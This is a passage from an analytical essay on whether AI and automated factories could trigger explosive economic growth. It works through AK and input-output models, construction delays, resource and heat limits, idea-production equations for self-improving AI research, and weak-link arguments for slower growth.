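If K includes the manufactured workers, then Y = A·K, where A is now output per unit of capital. Economists call this the AK model. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces several forecasts of explosive growth to it, and describes it as a Cobb-Douglas function in which capital's exponent is 1. An exponent of 1 is a strong assumption for an economy with human workers, but once capital includes the workers, the assumption requires only that doubling every input doubles output.

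If people reinvest a share s of output, and a share δ of capital wears out each year, capital grows by sY − δK. Dividing by K gives

growth rate = s·A − δ

Suppose capital is worth three years of output, people reinvest 80% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.8/3 − 0.05, or about 22% a year, and output doubles in 3.2 years. If people reinvested only 18%, roughly the share that goes to private investment in the United States today, growth would be 1%. Most of the speedup therefore comes from reinvesting more, which makes little sense today because there would be no one to staff the new factories.

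Trammell and Korinek get the same result from a production function in which the owners of capital decide how much of it to turn into robots:

Y = A·(zK)^α·(L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here z is the share of capital kept as ordinary equipment, L is the human workforce and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital could replace. If α is one-third, robots are worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that replaces one worker. From then on, one-third of each additional unit of capital goes to equipment and two-thirds to robots, and each unit adds the same amount to output.

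The 2025 revision of their review concludes that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. This would hold even if making consumer goods still required human workers. For example, if the production of capital goods were fully automated and capital grew by 22% a year, consumption would grow by about 7% a year, assuming capital had an exponent of one-third in the production function for consumer goods.

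### Why factories can double in weeks and the economy cannot

Hanson's estimate of a doubling every month is the fastest. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (2016), he supports it with the claim that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months.

A monthly doubling means a continuously compounded growth rate of about 830% a year. In the AK formula, even if people reinvested all output, growth that fast would require capital to be worth only about six weeks of output, instead of three years. Some factories may meet that condition, but an economy also needs power stations, mines and roads, which cost far more relative to what they produce each year.

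Suppose a machine shop costs $100 and makes $1,000 of machines a year. If shops needed nothing else, their number could double in 25 days. But suppose each shop also uses $300 of electricity a year, and a power station costs twice the value of the electricity it produces in a year. Each shop then needs $600 of power station, bringing the total capital to $700. That capital produces $1,000 of new capital a year, so doubling takes nearly six months. Each shop still works as fast as before, but most of its output now goes into power stations.

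### About a year, from input–output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes this kind of calculation for the whole US economy. It uses official tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that show what equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that robots and AI systems replace every worker and that industries otherwise keep their 2017 methods.

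The technical version is a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Its central equation, in slightly different symbols, is

x = Mx + Dx + g·Bx

where x is a list of every industry's annual output. Mx is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and g·Bx is the new capital they need if all of them are to grow at the rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g that such an economy can sustain, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

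The table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do today | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and computing has a price | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Structures take six months to come into use, equipment one month | 1.5 | 1.2 |
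| People consume part of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row uses a standard model of saving, which roughly halves the growth rate. In the article, Binder instead gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Competition between companies and countries might push reinvestment higher, because any that consumed more would soon fall behind.

Binder's economy grows faster than the AK example partly because it reinvests everything. Doing the same in the AK example would cut its doubling time to 2.4 years. Binder's economy also needs less capital per unit of output, because it builds factories rather than houses, shops and hospitals. Construction and machinery rise from about 6% of output to 37%.

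Robots and data centres make up only about 2% of output in this economy, but their cost clearly affects how fast it grows. In Binder's technical results, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. Growth would still be very fast, but these results do not support his claim that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and data centres would have no significant effect on it.

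The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* helps explain the gap between Hanson's figure of a month and Binder's of a year. Binder calculates how long each industry would take to produce its own contribution to doubling its capacity. Machine shops would take 19 days, machine tool makers 29 days, and solar power 1.6 years in an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Hanson's figure is plausible for the industries that make machines, but they cannot grow for long without the slower industries.

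The tables describe methods that firms chose when labour was expensive. Calculated without changes to those methods, the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with ever more equipment. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that use more labour and less capital. Doubling then takes four to eight months. Some of these gains in speed rest on extrapolating from small wage changes to nearly free labour, so they are much less certain than the original one-year estimate.

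Averages can also hide a bottleneck. In a discussion of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year, regardless of spending. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but conceded that he had not studied them in detail and that a larger industry category might hide the problem. Even with a small share of spending, chips could still limit growth if no other product can replace them.

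### Forethought's robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, also estimates about a year with present technology, using two simpler methods. The method they trust more compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturers added to their materials in 2022 with their $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value in new capital. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night and AI managers might make them two to four times as productive.

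The two-year figure assumes that none of the new capital is used to produce more until the full amount has been built. If the new factories started producing as soon as they were finished, doubling would take a little under a year and a half, before allowing for wear. The calculation also leaves out the capital of the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which Binder includes. These errors work in opposite directions, so the agreement with Binder is encouraging but not very precise.

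Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would cost much more than using existing ones, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in robot factories lowers it to about one year.

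This method relies on today's wages. The first million robots might earn $240,000 each, but a billion would drive down the price of their own work. The payback time is therefore a better guide to how eagerly investors would buy the first robots than to how fast the economy could double. Davidson and Hadshar also hedge their conclusion, ending their appendix by saying the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years".

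Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster, because making more of a product usually makes it cheaper. If the cost of robots halved with every three doublings in their number, which is the rate they cite for the economy as a whole, three doublings at one year each would be followed by three at six months, three at three months and so on. The series would take six years if nothing interrupted it. They suggest a limit of days or weeks per doubling, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They accept that any input whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

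### Construction time

Building delays cost more when growth is fast, because each new factory comes from the investment of an earlier, smaller economy. If capital takes τ years to come into use, Binder shows that the growth rate must satisfy

g = a·e^(−gτ)

where a is what the growth rate would be without a delay. With a six-month delay, an economy that would have grown by 80% a year grows by 59%, so it loses about a quarter of its growth rate. An economy that would have doubled every month loses about 70%, and doubles every three and a half months instead.

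Builders now take at least about six months to get a factory from groundbreaking to operation. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Because builders spend the money gradually during construction, the average delay between spending and operation is only about half the building time. Even so, for physical capital to double every month, robots would have to finish factories in weeks.

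### Physical output is not GDP

Binder measures growth in physical output, such as steel, electricity and machinery, and does not convert it into GDP, because market prices would change enormously if machines made more machines every year. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell says that real GDP "is not a quantity".

Statisticians calculate real growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose output of manufactured goods doubles every year, output of everything else stays constant, and people spend half their money on each. Real GDP then grows at a continuous rate of about 35%. If goods become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, real GDP grows by about 7%, even though output of goods still doubles. Growth would pass the usual threshold of 30% a year only if goods kept at least 38% of spending.

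In an economy that reinvests most of its output, most spending would go to factories and machines, so GDP could grow almost as fast as physical output. GDP would lag further behind if people spent more of their income on work that machines had not made cheaper. Binder argues that physical output matters more than GDP for military power and material living standards. His one-year doubling time is not a forecast that GDP will double every year, and comparing it directly with Hanson's growth modes can be misleading.

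### The first few years

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with a simple case in which investors put a share i of today's output into a separate automated sector every year. That sector reinvests everything and grows at a rate g. If capital is worth v years of output, the new sector matches the old economy after

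t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·v/i)

Suppose g is 60% and v is 3. Investing 13% of output, about the share the United States now spends on physical capital, doubles total output in 4.5 years. Investing 0.1% doubles it in 12.5 years. Cutting investment 130-fold less than triples the doubling time because the new sector soon supplies most of its own capital.

Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries and keeps consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy starts with little of them relative to its needs. Electricity and other utilities are already large and need expensive plant, so they take 2.4 years to double with round-the-clock production and 4.3 years without it. With a six-month building delay and half of output reinvested, utilities take 4.3 years to double even with round-the-clock production, but only another 2.3 years to double again. The number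 of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

Prices of physical goods would probably rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and builders. Factories might hire more people for a while. Tearing down unneeded buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, because people still use most buildings and few would make good factories.

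The model assumes a planner who chooses the best path from the first day. Real investors would hesitate, regulators might refuse permits, and the first automated factories would have faults. Binder argues that such problems would postpone the explosion without preventing it. That is reasonable for delays in getting started, but a lasting limit on construction or investment would reduce the growth rate itself.

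If Binder is right about the sequence, a boom in machinery and metals would appear well before total output doubled. In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported little evidence of such a boom in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

### Minerals, energy, land and heat

Land and minerals are in fixed supply, so output would rise by a somewhat smaller percentage than capital. If fixed resources have a 5% share of income, slightly above Trammell and Korinek's estimate, growth in the AK example would fall from 22% to 14% by the time capital had doubled ten times. With the 23% share that Hanson's 2001 model leaves for fixed inputs, growth would fall almost to zero. How long rapid growth lasts therefore depends heavily on how easily the economy can increase output without using more of these scarce resources.

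Binder's mineral-by-mineral estimates suggest that metals would not be much of an obstacle at first. In an economy five times as large as today's, miners would be digging poorer ores, and copper mines would need about twice as much capital per tonne. The effect on growth would be small, because mining is only about 1% of output. At ten times today's size, copper ores would approach a grade below which the metal is bound up in ordinary rock and could take hundreds of times as much energy to extract. However, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

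Oil would run short sooner, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. With round-the-clock production, switching to solar power and batteries raises Binder's doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, and switching to nuclear power raises it to 1.4. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply.

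Better technology might remove much of this drag. Binder has sketched a power system made of thin solar films that last one year instead of twenty-five years. Such a system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. That would be fast enough for Hanson's forecast, but the system relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder has no similar calculation for robots or chips.

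Land sets a more distant limit. The thin films would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. The world now uses 18 terawatts, so energy use could double a little over eight times before reaching that limit.

Other energy sources face a limit from heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, this limit will constrain AI in the coming decades more than a shortage of data or capital. Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If today's energy use doubled six times using nuclear or fossil fuels, Earth would have to radiate about 1% more heat and would warm by about 0.6°C, apart from any greenhouse effect. Ten doublings would add 15% and warm it by about 9°C. Solar panels largely avoid this problem because they use sunlight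 that was already arriving, but they need land.

If energy use rose in proportion to output, growth on Earth would run into serious physical limits after roughly eight to ten doublings. Hanson's hunting and farming modes each lasted about eight or nine doublings. At one doubling a year, the new mode would reach those limits in about a decade.

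## Automated research and growth that keeps accelerating

Binder's factories build more factories of the same kind, so their growth settles at a constant rate and later slows as land and ores run short. Machines that also did research could find better methods, which get more output from the same land, ores and factories. Growth might then settle at a higher constant rate, as in a new growth mode, or the rate might keep rising. The outcome depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

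### The idea equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 to allow for duplication, since two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery. The exponent β is above zero, which slows growth as technology advances, because people tend to find the easy ideas first.

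Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. Then R^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology, g. Growth is steady when the two balance, which gives

g = (λ/β)·n

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a value of 0.32 for the US economy, taken from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find. At that value, technology grows by just under 1% a year when the research workforce grows by 3% a year. Research effort has to rise almost ninefold (2^(1/0.32) ≈ 8.7) each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

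Computer chips are a well-known example. OpenAI (2026) cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The equation also implies that a one-time increase in research effort raises growth only temporarily. If R doubled overnight, discoveries would come up to twice as fast, but researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth would drift back to (λ/β)·n. Growth keeps accelerating only if the growth rate of research effort keeps rising.

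### A new constant rate or a rising one

If machines take over all research and their number grows at a rate that does not depend on what they discover, the formula for g still holds, with a larger n. Trammell and Korinek's estimate that the capacity for virtual researchers doubles every ten months corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 83% a year. With returns of 0.32, technology would then grow at a continuous rate of about 27% a year (about 30% with compounding) and double every 2.6 years. That would be far faster than today, but the rate would be constant, so it would be a new growth mode. It would last only as long as the supply of chips kept doubling.

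The result is different if discoveries themselves add to research effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the simplest case, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the amount of computing power. Research effort is then C·A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting this for R gives

growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

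With computing power fixed, the last exponent determines whether growth accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one needs, and growth slows. If they are equal, growth is constant. If λ is larger, growth keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The threshold for accelerating growth is therefore a return to research of 1, about three times the figure for the US economy as a whole.

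Partial automation can produce either outcome. Let machines do a share f of research tasks and H human researchers the rest, with R = H^(1−f)·(C·A)^f. If the number of human researchers grows at n and C is fixed, the steady growth rate is

g = (λ/β)·(1 − f)·n / (1 − f·λ/β)

The table uses returns of 1.25 and a human research workforce growing by 2% a year.

| Share of research automated | Long-run growth of technology |
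|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| One-half | 3.3% |
| Two-thirds | 5% |
| Three-quarters | 10% |
| 79% | 42% |
| 80% or more | no steady rate; growth keeps rising |

Below 80% automation, each further step raises growth to a faster constant rate. At 80%, the feedback becomes strong enough to keep growth accelerating. Long-run growth doubles when automation reaches two-thirds, which is already 83% of the way to that threshold. For any returns above 1, long-run growth doubles only after automation is more than halfway to the level that starts an explosion, so a doubling would be a late warning.

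### When output pays for more research

Better technology also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more machines and more research. Erdil and Besiroglu include this second loop by writing output as Y = A·K^b, where K is capital, including the machines that replace workers. They show that growth keeps accelerating if

λ/β + b > 1

If capital and all research effort, past and present, both doubled, the extra capital would multiply output by 2^b, and the extra research would multiply technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If b is 1, output would rise to 2.5 times its original level. Twice the resources would then produce more than twice the output, which allows more than twice the investment in the next round.

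The condition holds for any b above 0.68, so automated research could offset a good deal of scarcity. If land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income, b is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27. If they earn 23%, as in Hanson's 2001 model, the sum is still 1.09. An economy with that much scarcity would almost stop growing if it only copied its factories, but in this model research would keep it accelerating. The formula leaves out physical limits, so it can't be used to estimate how long the acceleration could last.

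Erdil and Besiroglu's case rests only partly on research. They calculate that output could grow by more than 30% a year without technological progress if the chips and electricity for one AI worker cost $15,000 and people saved at least 20% of output. This assumes that the software is as efficient as the human brain and that an AI worker can replace an average American worker. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and name regulation as one of the more serious obstacles.

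In a 2021 review for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson estimated the chance of explosive growth this century at over 10%. He combined a chance of over 30% that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI in time with a chance of over one-third that such AI would cause explosive growth. Much of the uncertainty was therefore about AI rather than economics. Economists in a survey that Davidson cited were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention advanced AI.

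### A network of feedback loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors rather than using a single idea equation, which treats all research as one activity. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps researchers design better chips, which in turn speed up software research.

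Feedback loops that are each too weak to make progress accelerate can be strong enough together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research enough to produce a further 0.8% improvement. Each round of improvement is then smaller than the last, and progress fades. Now suppose the same 1% also leads to a 0.5% improvement in chips, and every 1% improvement in chips leads to a 0.5% improvement in software. Better chips then add 0.25%, so a 1% improvement in software produces a further 1.05%, and progress accelerates.

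Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The six-year figure mainly shows how quickly growth could rise, and it depends on the large assumption that software research is already fully automated.

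A qualitative note from Forethought estimates how likely each of three feedback loops is to sustain accelerating AI progress on its own, once machines have automated AI research. The estimates are about 50% for better software, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The software loop is the least certain but could be the fastest, because it needs no new factories.

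### Two models of self-improving software

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the simple equation, enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, since no number of first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher. The model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

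AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for its own tasks, but the remaining human tasks limit the pace of the whole project. If capability improves without efficiency, the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

Tadepalli compares the growth in AI software efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in research staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these rates, measured in doublings, is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. Other estimates of the returns to software research range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. All are well above the 0.32 for the whole US economy.

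Tadepalli measures capability with a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The metric is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Excluding the part of this progress that came from more computing power, the returns are 3.45, well above 1.

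The inputs are highly uncertain, and both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations only sample the range of published evidence, so this figure is not an estimate of the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, and better data on how fast it improves would resolve more of the uncertainty than better data on all the other inputs combined. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back progress even if both conditions were met.

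Ord focuses more on the shape of the acceleration. In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four. Ord objects that every round of improvement takes some minimum time. A new training method takes months to put into practice, and new chipmaking machinery can take decades. If a round always takes at least a week, for example, only 52 rounds fit into a year, and the total improvement stays finite as long as each round's improvement is finite.

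Growth could still become far faster. If each round improved AI by 10%, and the time per round fell from a year to a week, the doubling time would fall from 7.3 years to 7.3 weeks and stay there until AI approached some upper limit. Ord finds it quite plausible that AI would improve exponentially at human speed, accelerate for a period, and then improve exponentially at a faster, machine speed. A change of growth mode follows the same pattern. The acceleration that the idea equation extends to infinity may be only the transition between two constant growth rates.

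Tadepalli's model does not distinguish sustained acceleration from growth that reaches infinity, so the two papers differ on how an explosion would end. They also seem to differ on models that include only efficiency. Ord regards such models as a rough lower bound, since AI could also become more intelligent, whereas Tadepalli thinks they overstate the chance of an explosion. This is mostly because Ord is discussing models in which AI can already do research as well as people, while in Tadepalli's model some tasks always remain for humans.

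A more serious disagreement concerns METR's measure, which Tadepalli uses to estimate how much research AI can do. Ord points out that the measure could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. If Ord is right, capability could be the real obstacle, even though its estimated returns are high.

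### Evidence from AI companies

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative.

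This is better evidence than companies had offered before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of staff. It concluded that the survey was not very informative, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

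The rate of progress could double without the feedback being self-sustaining, because a large increase in research effort could have a temporary effect that fades as ideas become harder to find. A rate that kept rising while computing power and staff grew no faster than before would be stronger evidence of self-sustaining feedback. According to Ord, it would still not be conclusive, because measurements over a limited period cannot rule out a later slowdown.

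In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in October its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Longer tasks need more supervision. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that people still chose the research priorities.

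Machines are doing much more research work, but the value of that work is not known to have grown as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents had worked less than people. If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of a researcher's time, total research effort would have quadrupled. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific results. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also increased substantially.

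Agents have done much worse at producing important new ideas. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully match it. This is only one test of one method, but it suggests that agents can speed up much of the daily work of research while people supply many of the ideas it depends on.

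### One loop among thousands

Hanson doubts that self-improving AI deserves so much attention. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argues that if thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible feedback loops among them. For example, dense cities produce more innovations, some of which make taller buildings and denser cities possible. Good tutorial videos teach skills that help people make better tutorial videos. Hanson counts perhaps five jumps in growth in all of history, including those before humans, so almost none of these loops can have caused a jump. A loop that merely sounds plausible is therefore very unlikely to cause the next one.

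Davidson's 2021 review suggests a reply, because it describes the loop from ideas to output to more researchers as an old one. On this account, which resembles Kremer's, the loop drove past acceleration until birth rates fell, and AI workers would restore it. The reply is only as persuasive as the claim that ideas drove past growth, which is still disputed. Davidson thought ideas probably played an important role, but accepted that structural changes around the Industrial Revolution also mattered.

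Researchers can also estimate the strength of a loop, and a good estimate should count for more than the poor record of loops in general. For software alone, the estimates lie on both sides of the threshold, so the strong additional argument that Hanson asks for is still missing. The case is much stronger when growing output also pays for more machines and research, because the sum in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is then well above 1. But that combination includes Hanson's preferred cause, factories that can make workers. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automated research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it on its own.

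Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether factories will be making machine workers before an intelligence explosion begins. Hanson reasoned that they will if the explosion needs machines at least as smart as people. But so far, AI has gone further in research laboratories than in factories, so partly automated research could speed up the development of the machines that Hanson expected to come first.

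## Tasks that machines cannot speed up

The strongest economic argument against a much faster growth mode is that, although machines will become extremely productive, output also depends on work they do not speed up, and this work will limit growth however quickly everything else improves. The dispute is mostly about how long people would still have to do such work, and how much more of it they could do once machines had freed them from other jobs.

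### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea, known as cost disease, to AI. When a product gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it but often still spend less on it overall. A hairdresser serves about as many customers an hour as fifty years ago, but salons have to raise pay to match other employers. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to televisions, and slow-improving work takes a growing share of spending.

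Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of goods raises the quantity people buy, relative to other things, by only 0.5%. Suppose people spend half their income on goods, whose productivity grows by 10% a year, and half on care, whose productivity never changes. The economy at first grows by 5% a year. After 46 years, goods are a hundred times cheaper relative to care but take only 9% of spending, and growth has fallen to 0.9% even though productivity in goods still grows by 10% a year.

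### A tenfold limit

The same reasoning applies to the tasks that go into producing something. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a CES combination of many tasks:

Y = (α₁·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amount of each task done, and each α is a task's weight. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and an unlimited amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

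Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that people keep tasks with 10% of the weight. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/H)

where M is the output of the machine tasks and H that of the human tasks. Both start at 1, and H stays there.

| Output of machine tasks | Total output | Machine tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8% |
| unlimited | 10 | 0% |

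Unlimited machine output therefore makes the economy at most ten times as large. More generally, if machines supply unlimited amounts of tasks that now take a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The value of σ makes an enormous difference when s is large.

| Work that becomes unlimited | s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
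| Half of all paid labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but 10% | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit on σ because they include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. The second row is their rough allowance for all the work a person can do remotely on a computer. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs in a later calculation and still finds a gain of only 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

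The limit disappears when σ = 1. Hanson's 2001 model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so its variant with human-only jobs can still grow by 31% a year indefinitely.

### What freed workers could do

The tenfold limit holds only if people do no more of the human tasks than before, even after machines take over all their other work. If workers were evenly spread across tasks at the start, ten times as many could now do the remaining 10%. H would rise to 10, and the limit on total output from 10 to 100.

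In reply to the weak-links argument, Binder says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This figure is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). If σ were 0.5, the limit would be 400-fold.

However, this optimistically assumes that the remaining tasks employ only a twentieth of the workforce at the start and that everyone else can learn them. If they already employed a quarter of all workers, production could grow only fourfold before running short of workers. Former drivers could probably learn to look after children much sooner than to perform surgery.

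A 20-fold rise takes 4.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit in a little over four years. Binder expects people to have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. If so, those tasks would at most delay growth. If only humans could ever do them, growth would slow after fewer doublings than either the hunting or the farming mode lasted, and the burst would hardly count as a growth mode. It would still transform the world, since even tenfold growth spread over thirty years would average 8% a year.

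### Steady growth through electricity and computers

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet each changed daily life during that period, but none permanently raised the growth rate. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

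In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school, Jones suggested that growth has stayed at about 2% because new technologies kept arriving as older ones ran out of easy improvements. AI might be the next such technology and keep growth at 2% for another fifty years. Jones called this a hypothesis and thought much faster growth within 25 years was also possible.

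The record is good evidence that a technology can be very important without raising the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about machines that replace workers altogether, since all earlier technologies left people with essential work. One would also expect growth within a single growth mode to stay steady through many inventions.

Aghion and colleagues show how growth could stay steady even as machines take over nearly everything. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so it does more of each, and income per person grows at the rate

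g = θ / (1 − σ)

where θ is the fraction that machines take over each year. If σ is 0.5 and θ is 1%, growth is 2% a year. People would still do 37% of the original tasks after a century and 14% after two. Yet labour would keep about two-thirds of income, because the machine tasks become so cheap.

Both the weak links and the slow pace of automation keep growth slow in this example. If machines took over 15% of the remaining tasks each year, the same formula would give growth of 30%, provided that investment could keep up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical pace of automation in the United States is about 2%.

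Complementary tasks alone also do not guarantee labour a large share of income. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, machines improve without limit at every task as they gather data. Automation then outpaces cost disease, and in the long run capital does all the work. This result depends on the assumption that no task is permanently beyond machines. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that the innovation-network model of Davidson and colleagues also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

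### Simulated futures with weak links

To estimate how fast automation has advanced, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These shares and official data on output imply that machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth since then, however much the machines improved.

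These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If automation was actually half as fast, the machines' minimum lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

They then simulate the future with a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. In one version, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points. Each version has three possible endings.

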